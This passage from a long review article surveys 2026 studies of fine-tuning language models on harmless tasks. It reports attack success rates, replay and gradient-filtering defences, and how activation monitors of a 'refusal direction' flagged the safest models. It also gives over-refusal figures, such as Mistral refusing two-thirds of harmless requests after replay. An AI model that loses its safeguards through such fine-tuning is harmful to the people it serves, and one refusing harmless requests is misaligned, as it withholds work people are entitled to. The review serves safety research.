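Kong and colleagues attribute the decline largely to conflict between tasks. They found that the similarity between each task's gradient and the average gradient over all tasks dropped quickly up to about 40 tasks, then levelled off. But this similarity would drop as tasks were added even if the tasks were unrelated. If N gradients are perpendicular and equally large, the similarity between each one and their average is 1/√N, which is 0.32 for 10 tasks, 0.16 for 40 and 0.08 for 160. That curve also drops quickly and then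 flattens. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the tasks conflicted.

Less training per task may also have contributed. Kong and colleagues do not say whether they increased total training with the number of tasks. If every model had the same number of updates, each task in the set of 160 got a sixteenth as much training as it would have in a set of 10.

The paper's own method, M3DT, does better by reducing how many tasks share the same parameters. It first trains a common network on all the tasks, then adds modules called experts, each trained on a small group of tasks while the common network stays fixed. Finally, it trains a router to combine the experts. With 174 million parameters, M3DT scored 78.2 on 160 tasks, compared with 71.7 for the standard model of almost the same size. It still scored 76.7 when the tasks were grouped at random.

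This seems to be good evidence that sharing parameters caused the damage, but M3DT also gives each task more training. In a version with 40 experts, each trains on about four tasks for 200,000 updates, or about 50,000 updates per task. A standard model trained on 160 tasks for a million updates would get 6,250 per task. When the researchers trained all the experts and the router together on all the tasks, the score was only 67.3, so separating the tasks clearly helped. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from less interference and how much from more training.

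### Tasks that make each other easier

Adding tasks can also reduce the capacity a model needs. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained very small transformers on ListOps, which consists of nested arithmetic problems such as max(3, min(7, 4, 9)). The operations included maximum, minimum, median, addition and multiplication. The results of addition and multiplication were reduced to a remainder, much as in the number sequences. For each mixture of operations, the researchers trained models of many sizes and estimated the smallest that could reliably learn a given operation.

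Addition was among the hardest operations to learn alone. When the remainders came from division by 20, models that also trained on multiplication could learn addition with about 2.5 times fewer parameters. Over a range of non-prime divisors, the average reduction was a factor of 3.6. Models that first trained on maximum and median and then moved to addition could learn it with about seven times fewer parameters.

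The easier operations seem to help by teaching the model useful facts about numbers. In models that learned addition together with multiplication, the internal representations separated odd numbers from even ones and grouped numbers by their remainders. This structure was weak or missing in models that learned only addition. When the researchers trained models on maximum, median and addition together, the structure appeared before accuracy on addition rose.

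They tested this explanation by replacing the addition table with a random one, in which A + B still equals B + A but the answers have no arithmetic pattern. If maximum and median help by teaching the order of numbers, they should not help with this table, and they made it harder to learn. The paper gives the mixed models' best accuracy on the random table as 60% in one place and about 20% in another, but either figure supports the explanation.

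Addition also gained nothing from being learned with a task that alternately adds and subtracts, even though the two involve very similar steps. Both and colleagues found that models represented numbers differently for the two tasks when they learned them separately, and that much of this structure disappeared when models learned them together. Multiplication did not help addition when the divisors were prime. Learning multiplication with a prime divisor alongside both addition and maximum took about 30% more parameters than learning it alone.

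This may help explain the collapse of addition in IntWorld. Subtraction was one of the tasks that Meng and colleagues added when they went from eight to 16. If subtraction and addition need different representations in IntWorld too, subtraction may have used capacity without making addition easier. Removing only subtraction from the 16 tasks and testing addition again would show whether subtraction was responsible.

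This also makes it hard to predict from a description whether a new task will help or harm a safety behaviour. Learning to answer harmless questions on a subject might not help a model refuse dangerous requests on the same subject, or vice versa, even though the two tasks seem as closely related as addition and alternating addition. But learning to recognise deception in fiction might help it recognise deceptive requests. These examples are speculative, and Both and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to natural language or larger models.

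### Forgetting in a model that is nearly full

The models so far have mostly learned their tasks together. The Spanish fine-tuning experiment by Marek and colleagues offers a way to tell whether a task added later overwrites earlier learning needlessly or because the model lacks capacity.

The penalty for changing predictions on self-generated text should steer fine-tuning towards parameters that serve both the old skill and the new one, if such parameters exist. Any forgetting that remains therefore suggests that the model cannot improve at one skill without getting worse at the other. Of the two versions compared, only the one with 850 times as much pretraining showed such forgetting.

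Both versions had the same number of tasks, so adding more tasks cannot explain the difference. They differed in how much the model had already learned in pretraining. A model of the same size can therefore handle the same new task well early in pretraining and badly later. This result fits a shortage of capacity but does not fully rule out other effects of very long pretraining, which may, for example, make a network's predictions more sensitive to any change in its parameters.

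A developer could test a safety behaviour the same way, by fine-tuning a model with the penalty and checking whether refusals still decline. If they did not, the model would have had room for both the new task and refusal. A decline would be harder to interpret, because the penalty protects only what appears in the generated text. A model that writes freely may rarely produce a harmful request followed by a refusal, so the penalty might do little to preserve refusals even if the model had plenty of spare capacity. For the test to be informative, the developer would have to include harmful requests among the prompts and let the original model answer them.

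## Fine-tuning on three tasks in a row while measuring refusal

The experiments on arithmetic, number sequences and robots varied the number of tasks but did not measure refusal. Several studies from 2026 measured it in a different setting, fine-tuning a finished chat model on one harmless task after another and testing it on harmful requests along the way. The new training data contain no refusals, so refusal has no weight in the loss.

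In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks: generating code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. They used all six possible task orders and measured the attack success rate after each task. Averaged over the orders, the rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

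### A new adapter for each task

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, B and A together have only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. After each task, they added BA to W permanently and trained a new adapter on top for the next task.

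Each task had 5,000 examples, and the models went through them three times. The safety test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

### Attack success rates in all six orders

The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, after the first, second and third task. The bottom row is the average over the task orders.

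| Order of tasks | Mistral, 1st | Mistral, 2nd | Mistral, 3rd | Llama, 1st | Llama, 2nd | Llama, 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, German, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| German, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, German | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
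| German, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, German | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| *Average* | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

The rate ended higher than it started in every order. Gemma-2-9B degraded less when fine-tuned in the same six orders. Its rate started at 2.1% and ended between 5.8% and 15.4%, with an average of 8.5%.

The averages flatten early rather than climbing steadily with each task, which suggests that the number of tasks isn't what mattered. About three-quarters of Mistral's total increase and nearly two-thirds of Llama's came with the first task. Mistral's average fell slightly with the third.

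The effect of a task depended heavily on its content and its position in the sequence. Science questions raised the rate on both models in every position. Code raised it by 7 points on Mistral and 25 on Llama when it came first, but when it came last, it lowered the rate in both orders, by up to 15 points on Mistral and 14 on Llama. On Llama, science questions added about 5 points as the first task and 13 or 22 as the last, depending on the order of the two earlier tasks.

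Small changes in the table mean little, because a single request changes a rate by 0.4 points. The differences between task orders are too large to dismiss this way. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the first order with three random seeds, the final rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama. Across different orders, the final rates differed by up to 18 points on Mistral and 33 on Llama.

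The attack success rate can fall even if the model has not started refusing again. The test counts only harmful answers, so a model that responds to a harmful request with irrelevant code also counts as safe. This may explain some of the falls after training on code.

### Three portions of one task

As a control, the researchers divided the code task into three portions of about 1,667 examples and trained on them in sequence, with a new adapter each time. The attack success rate rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. Training on three different tasks had raised it by an average of 16.6 points on Mistral and 27.7 on Llama, so a model can become much more vulnerable to attacks even when trained on only one task.

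The control used only a third as many examples and updates as the runs with three tasks, so it cannot show how much the variety contributed. A fairer comparison is with the first stage of the runs that began with code, which used the same number of code examples and updates in a single stage. In that stage, the rate rose by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. Dividing the same amount of training into three stages therefore seems to have worsened the damage on Mistral and made little difference on Llama. Each new stage restarts the learning-rate schedule with large steps, which may have moved Mistral's weights further even though the task was the same. But these results come from one seed.

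The amount of fine-tuning data may also matter less than expected. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 model on 100 harmless instructions raised the attack success rate from 0% to 67.0%, while using 5,000 raised it to only 67.9%. If most of the damage happens that quickly, later tasks would add less, which would fit the early flattening in the averages.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show that safety declines over a sequence of fine-tuning tasks, but not that the decline depends on the number of different tasks. Isolating that effect would require comparing 15,000 examples of one task with 5,000 examples of each of three, divided into the same number of stages, and they did not run that comparison.

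### Good task scores, poor refusals

A developer who judged these models only by their performance on the new tasks would have been satisfied. Mistral's score for code, which measures how closely its output matches the correct code, rose from 9.8 to about 54. Ordinary fine-tuning and three methods meant to protect safety all produced final code scores between 53.2 and 54.1, but the resulting models' attack success rates ranged from 1.0% to 69.6%.

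Retesting the earlier tasks would not have helped much either. With ordinary fine-tuning, scores on the first two tasks fell from their peaks by an average of about 2 points at most. The models kept what they had learned from the new data but lost refusal behaviour, which that data did not contain.

Before fine-tuning, Llama refused 72.4% of the requests in OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks, it refused about 12%. Users might therefore have complained less, and a team that tracked only over-refusal would have seen a clear improvement while harmful answers became more common.

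### Copying refusals and copying the original model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested two forms of replay. They mixed the same 500 examples into the training data for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a suspiciously worded but harmless request with a helpful answer. The loss was

L = task loss + β × (cross-entropy on the stored answers) + α × (mean squared difference from the original model's logits).

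Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. In supervised replay (β = 1, α = 0), the model learns to write the stored refusals and helpful answers. In logit distillation (β = 0, α = 1), it learns to match the scores that the original model gave to each token of those answers. The researchers also tried both together.

Replay examples made up 9% of the training data, but they could account for a much larger share of the loss because the researchers averaged the loss over replay tokens separately from the loss over task tokens. With supervised replay, even one replay example in a minibatch (the small group of examples the model processes at once) counted as much as all the task examples combined.

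The next table gives final rates in per cent, averaged over three of the six orders. XSTest is another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Method | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal (OR-Bench-hard) | Mistral, over-refusal (XSTest) | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal (OR-Bench-hard) | Llama, over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
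| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Logit distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Supervised replay almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Llama already refused so many of these requests that there was little room for an increase. The increase was clearer on XSTest, where over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Task scores reflected neither the over-refusal nor the earlier harmful answers.

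Distillation kept both models close to where they had started. This worked well for limiting Llama's harmful answers, but it also preserved Llama's excessive caution and left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, a similar form of distillation did best of the methods tested after a single task. The researchers had first given the models safety training, so distillation was preserving better behaviour than Mistral's.

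With both forms of replay, the order of tasks mattered much less. Across all six orders, Mistral's final attack success rate stayed between 6.2% and 8.8%, and Llama's between 0.8% and 2.1%. The remaining over-refusal depended partly on the mix of stored examples. In two orders on Mistral, when half of the 500 examples were harmless requests, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard was 11 to 15 points lower and the attack success rate was 1 to 6 points higher.

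The replay runs also had about 10% more updates than ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers ran the extra updates without either replay loss, the average attack success rate changed by at most 3.3 points, so they cannot explain the benefit. The researchers did not have people check the automated judges. They also tested only direct requests, so the low rates don't show that replay protects a model against more elaborate attacks.

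These results also help to explain why refusal declined. With distillation, the models learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, while their attack success rates stayed slightly below their starting values. The models evidently had enough capacity for both the new tasks and refusal, unlike the model in the Spanish experiment by Marek and colleagues, which had little capacity left. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrote refusal because nothing in the loss penalised the change.

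A developer who adapts someone else's model may not have its original safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026) instead has the model generate the replay examples. In one comparison, this reduced a fine-tuned Llama 3 model's rate of harmful responses from 6.28% to 0.58%.

### When the refusal direction moves

Monitoring refusal through a model's activations might take less work than sending the model hundreds of requests. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single direction in the activations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used their method to find this direction, averaging the activations at one layer over 112 harmful prompts and subtracting the average over 112 harmless ones. They repeated the measurement after fine-tuning and compared the new direction with the original by cosine similarity, where 1 means the direction has not changed.

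On Mistral, the similarity was 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.72 after supervised replay, so the direction had turned by a little over 40 degrees in both cases. But the model answered 69.6% of the harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and only 1.0% after supervised replay. After distillation, the similarity was 0.98 and the attack success rate was 46.7%. Llama's direction also moved furthest under supervised replay, which produced the lowest attack success rate. A monitor that detected movement in the direction would have flagged the models that gave the fewest harmful answers.

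One reason is that similarity reflects the size of any change from the original model, good or bad. If Mistral's refusal direction barely moves, Mistral may keep answering about half of all harmful requests.

A model can also stop relying on the direction that researchers are tracking. To test this, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the direction from the activations x:

x′ = x − r(r·x), where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1.

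For each model, the researchers removed the direction extracted from that model and tested the effect on 60 harmful prompts they had not used to find it. Removing the direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after supervised replay. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the replay model, so refusal there must have depended mainly on something else, perhaps another direction or another layer. The researchers tested only one layer per model, so they could not tell which.

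Young's theory of the alignment tax assumes that a single direction captures safety reasonably well. The original Llama fits that assumption much better than the same model after supervised replay. Developers still have to test refusal to find out whether fine-tuning has damaged it.

### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to protect safety without replaying refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, they fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They left out the task examples that would change each model most.

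They computed the gradient of the loss for each example, whose length indicates how much training on that example would change the parameters. They dropped examples with unusually high or low losses, then trained on the 20% of each batch with gradient lengths closest to the median. In a preliminary test on the general instructions, training on the examples with the longest gradients raised the attack success rate more than training on randomly chosen ones, while training on examples near the median raised it less.

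The attack success rates below, in per cent, are averages over the four stages of training. The last column gives the average change in scores on earlier tasks, in percentage points, after ordinary fine-tuning on later ones.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, random selection | Attack success, selection by gradient | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | −1.7 |
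| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | −18.5 |

Random selection also lowered the attack success rate, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on fewer examples. Selection by gradient lowered it considerably further, and Llama still averaged 46.4% on the new tasks, compared with 46.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 2.1% on Qwen2.5 and 3.2% on Llama, so both models clearly became less safe. But averages over the four stages do not show whether the rate rose with each new task. The rate varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points for Llama after ordinary fine-tuning. Task order mattered here too. With random selection, Llama's rate was 31.9% in the main order but 7.8% and 15.5% in two others.

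Qwen3 forgot far more of its earlier tasks than the other two models, yet it had the lowest attack success rate. Its mathematics score fell from 76.6% to 44.1% after it learned to answer medical questions. Llama kept its earlier scores but had the highest attack success rate. The models differed in many other ways, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. But a developer who treated forgotten tasks as a warning about safety would have been least worried about Llama, the model most vulnerable to attack.

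The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short target answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. The original models tend to write at length, so a target of a few words produces a large error. If the answers to the science questions in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment were also short, this might help explain why those questions consistently did damage, but neither study tests the connection.

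### Keeping updates away from safety

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) kept all the examples but restricted how training on them could change the model. They first used 500 safety examples to find the directions in an adapter's parameters that the model's safe answers were most sensitive to. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of that sensitivity.

During training on a task, they subtracted from each gradient g the part that lay along these directions:

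g′ = g − VVᵀg,

where the columns of V are the protected directions. They relaxed this rule in layers that mattered less for safety, and added a penalty for changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. After each task, they tested refusal on 200 other harmful requests. If the refusal rate had fallen more than 5% below its starting value, they briefly trained the model on safety examples again.

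The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after each of five tasks. The score averages the percentages for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding social bias, so higher is safer.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
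| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell after every task, and the drops grew larger over the first three tasks. Task order hardly mattered, with the final score staying between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders of medicine, law and code. This looks much more like an effect of task count than the results of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado do, although here too the amount of training increased with each task.

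These figures warrant caution. The score combines refusal with truthfulness and bias, so it does not show how refusal alone changed. An average of 91.4 requires at least 74% on each of the three parts, but Bach and colleagues measured only about 40% on the same truthfulness test after fine-tuning newer models. They may have scored it differently, though. Guo and colleagues also give 91.4 as both the combined score and the starting refusal rate for their alarm.

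SafeAnchor lowered the average task score only slightly after three tasks, from 62.7 to 61.4. Most of the safety improvement came from restricting the gradients, which raised the safety score from 43.6 to 82.4 before the researchers added the penalty and the alarm. An adapter for one matrix has 131,072 parameters, so blocking about eight directions leaves plenty of others for learning a task. This is further evidence that ordinary fine-tuning overwrites safety behaviours needlessly.

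Mixing in 10% safety data worked much less well for Guo and colleagues than supervised replay at a similar proportion did for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. One reason may be that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave replay examples extra weight, but the two studies also used different safety data and measures.

Guo and colleagues do not report an over-refusal rate, so SafeAnchor may make models refuse more harmless requests without this showing in their scores. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found this side effect with SafeLoRA, an older method that alters adapters after training to fit the weight changes the original developers made when they turned the base model into a chat model. On Llama, SafeLoRA reduced the average attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the same setting gave an attack success rate of 72.4%, no better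 than the 69.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. A stricter setting, tested in only one task order, lowered Mistral's rate to 50.4%, slightly below that of the original model.

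## Why one harmless fine-tuning task can weaken refusal

When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral and Llama on three tasks in a row, most of the damage to refusal occurred during the first. A single harmless task can therefore weaken refusal, and it is easier to study than a sequence. The model may lack the capacity for both the new task and refusal. Or it may have enough capacity, but training may damage refusal unnecessarily because of the direction in which updates move the parameters or how the loss weights the tokens.

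Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* As *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* recounts, they undid GPT-3.5's safety training with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusal. Later, He and colleagues showed that some harmless examples do more damage than others, and that they could find these by looking for examples whose gradients are similar to those of harmful ones.

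### A hundred harmless examples

That finding suggests an explanation called *gradient conflict*, in which the updates that lower the loss on the new task also raise the loss on refusals. If this is right, a developer could protect refusal by leaving out the conflicting examples.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests this on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used the chat model as released and two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They then trained all the parameters of each model on 100 instructions from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. This took only 25 updates, with five passes through the data in batches of 20.

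They compared 100 random instructions with the 100 that conflicted least, according to two published ranking methods. The first ranks examples by how closely their gradients resemble the gradient of harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Before | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting, first ranking | 100 least conflicting, second ranking |
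|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Extra safety training, 256 examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Extra safety training, 10,000 examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding conflict reduced the rate from 83.0% to 54.2% in one case, but in another the rate rose by 7 points. The researchers describe the damage as comparable across the sets of examples and conclude that conflict is not the primary cause. The 29-point drop still suggests that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but choosing examples in advance to avoid it does not prevent the damage. Gradients also change during training, so an example that does not conflict at the start may do so a few updates later.

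These runs damaged general performance as well as refusal, so a developer who ran any general test would have noticed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, the released Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000.

Training only a LoRA adapter gave very different results. After training on 100 examples, the released Llama's attack success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4%, but the rates for the versions with extra safety training rose from zero to 24.5% and 11.0%. After training on 5,000 examples, the released model's rate rose to 44.8%, while its MMLU score fell by only about 3 points and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose by 2.5. This is much closer to silent degradation than the collapse after 25 updates to all the parameters.

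### Task scores and attack success rise together

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* tracks refusal through longer fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. The researchers trained three chat models on school mathematics or writing database queries, and measured attack success after 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data. They also tested a method that filters the updates. All figures are percentages, and the task scores are those after five passes.

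| Model and task | Attack success before | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 5 passes, filtered | Task score, ordinary | Task score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama, queries | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 42.0 | 1.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Mistral, queries | 23.6 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 62.4 | 4.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
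| Qwen, mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 0.3 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen, queries | 12.1 | 27.0 | 39.4 | 52.8 | 1.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

(A second set of results in the same paper gives 21.8% instead of 27.0% for Qwen on queries after five passes.)

Attack success rose with every extension of ordinary training. The researchers report that task scores generally kept rising too, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the best task score would tend to choose one of the least safe. After five passes, Llama already scored 98.3% on queries, measured by word overlap with the correct query. The next 15 passes could add at most 1.7 points to that score, but attack success rose by 16.5 points over those passes.

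The filtered runs make it unlikely that this pattern comes from a shortage of capacity, where each further detail the model learns about the task leaves less room for refusal.

Like SafeAnchor, the filter relies on refusal being concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, the ten main directions accounted for 85% of the refusal gradient, compared with 45% of the mathematics gradient and 35% of the query gradient. During ordinary training, the similarity between refusal and task gradients fluctuated around zero and was often negative, so many updates worked against refusal.

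The filter removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the main refusal directions, but only when the task gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient for one stored refusal. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the refusal gradient is (0, 1), their inner product is −1, so the filter changes the task gradient to (3, 0).

With the same models, data and number of passes, filtering kept attack success at or below 4.2% and lowered task performance by at most half a point. The models therefore had enough capacity for both refusal and the new task, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models did.

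Filtered training on mathematics strengthened Mistral's refusal, reducing its attack success rate from 23.6% to 1.8%, although the training data contained no refusals. One reason may be that the filter blocks updates that weaken refusal but keeps those that happen to strengthen it, so the model gradually becomes more likely to refuse. It could then also refuse harmless requests more often.

### Why random updates should do little harm

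Fine-tuning a language model on mathematics can weaken refusal. This may seem surprising because, if refusal depends on only a few directions among billions of parameters, an unrelated task should almost never change the model along those directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formalises this expectation as a null model and explains why it fails.

They measure harm as the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the harm is approximately

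½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in each direction. The formula has the same form as the one given earlier for interference in a network with fixed features.

In the null model, fine-tuning moves the n parameters a distance η in a uniformly random direction. Each of the n orthogonal directions gets 1/n of the squared distance on average, so the expected harm is η²/(2n) times the sum of the sensitivities in F.

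Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, and refusal depends only on ten directions in parameter space, all equally. On average, a random update puts 10 parts in 7 billion of its squared length into those directions, so it does about one 700-millionth of the harm of an equally long update along one of them.

Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this, so some assumption must be wrong. Springer and colleagues reject two. The task determines the direction of the updates, so they are not random, and the sensitive directions shift as the parameters change.

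The simplest alternative explanation is that the task gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. Movement along those directions then grows in proportion to training time, and harm grows with the square of training time. The frequent conflicts between refusal and task gradients fit this explanation. Springer and colleagues are more interested in tasks whose gradients initially avoid the sensitive directions.

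### How training can bend towards refusal

A model with two parameters, x and y, is enough to show how such a task could still do harm. Both parameters start at 0. Changing x has no effect on refusal, but changing y in either direction harms it by 5y². The fine-tuning loss is

−x + 0.2xy.

At the start, this loss slopes only along x, so the first small step leaves refusal intact. Once x has grown, the second term gives the loss a slope of 0.2x along y, and training begins to change y as well. After training for a time t, x is about t and y is about −0.1t². The harm grows with the fourth power of t, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, from about 0.003 at t = 0.5 to about 0.05 at t = 1.

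A developer who compared gradients only at the start would find no conflict. This could help explain why the least conflicting examples still damaged Llama's refusals, though an imperfect ranking could also explain it.

For a full model, the change in the parameters early in training is approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg,

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Even if g avoids the sensitive directions, Hg may not. Springer and colleagues call this *curvature coupling* and write γ for its strength. They conclude that harm grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴, which would make an initially invisible decline look sudden.

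The argument assumes that refusal depends on a few sharply sensitive directions, that the initial task gradient nearly avoids them, and that γ is not zero. It also treats training as continuous movement over a smooth loss surface and applies only close to the original model. When the sensitive directions rotate during training, the result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

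The main version also assumes that the original model already gives ideal safe answers, so no change can make it safer. A weaker version assumes only that any small change does at least a minimum amount of harm. Neither version fits Mistral well, because Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test before fine-tuning, and training on code sometimes lowered that rate.

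The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It subtracts an error that may be of order t³, which for small t can be larger than the t⁴ term that is supposed to remain. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴. The two-parameter example avoids this problem because its harm is exactly quadratic in y, but the general law is better treated as unproven.

Springer and colleagues call the decline "structurally inevitable", but that follows only if a task has the coupling they assume. They did not measure this coupling because calculating the second derivatives would have taken too much computation. Their experiments confirmed that refusal's sensitivity to weight changes was concentrated in a few directions, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along them. That distance does not show whether fine-tuning curved towards those directions or moved along them from the start.

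One study fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and used another model to rate the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. When all the parameters were trained, the distance was greater for datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful answers than for ordinary harmless data. The distance did not identify 100 Alpaca examples that researchers had chosen because they were likely to do damage, and with LoRA it was not clearly related to harmfulness.

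Some harmless tasks did not make Llama measurably more harmful. Its harmfulness rating was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems. It was also 1.10 after Llama was trained to summarise dialogues. However, training on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen's rating from 1.24 to 3.63.

Even if curvature does bend training towards the refusal directions, a developer can correct for this as training continues. The filter in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* recalculates those directions whenever it finds a conflict. According to the paper's analysis, the remaining harm shrinks as the learning rate is reduced. Curvature would then be a reason to update the filter often, but it wouldn't mean that protection must fail.

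### How token counts distribute the loss

The direction of an update also depends on how much weight each token has in the loss. Heimann and Jacob illustrate this with fine-tuning on housing law. Each of their 1,176 examples is a question about whether a state's law contains some rule, and the correct output is a yes or no followed by a legal citation.

Each answer is one token, while the citation averages 16. Citations make up 81.4% of the 23,093 tokens in the loss, connecting words 13.5% and answers 5.1%. Most of the loss weight therefore falls on citation strings, even if the developer wants the model to learn the law.

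Heimann and Jacob let the developer choose how strongly weight depends on token count. If group c has n_c tokens, its loss share is

n_c^α / (the sum of n^α over all groups).

With α = 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With α = 0, every group has the same share, so the answers' share rises from 5.1% to a third, about 6.5 times its usual size. Negative values of α give the smallest group the most weight.

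The change helped Qwen3.5 9B learn the answers. Heimann and Jacob measured how well the model ranked states that have a given rule above states that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.56 before training, 0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.76 with equal shares. It recalled citations almost equally well under both weightings. When the loss excluded the other tokens, the model learned the answers about as well as with equal shares, but its recall of citations fell from 0.98 to 0.38.

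Averaging loss over all tokens can also hide the benefit of such a change. In an experiment on computer code, the researchers divided tokens into seven groups. Giving each group an equal share reduced Qwen's average loss across the groups by 19.2% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the average per token hardly changed. Much of the room for improvement was in programming keywords, which made up less than 1% of the tokens.

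Giving refusals more weight is also only a partial remedy. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* mixed safety examples into fine-tuning and varied their weight relative to the task. The range of weights that preserved safety while still improving task performance was fairly wide for code but narrow for mathematics, so a weight that works for one product could fail for another.

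### The same mathematics problems, weighted differently

Heimann and Jacob measured a drop in refusals after training a small Qwen model on school mathematics. They were testing whether reweighting a harmless task changes how much it damages refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B with LoRA on 2,000 problems with worked solutions from GSM8K. None of the loss was assigned to refusal at any point, and they varied only how they divided it between the reasoning in each solution and the final answer, which made up 5.1% of the tokens.

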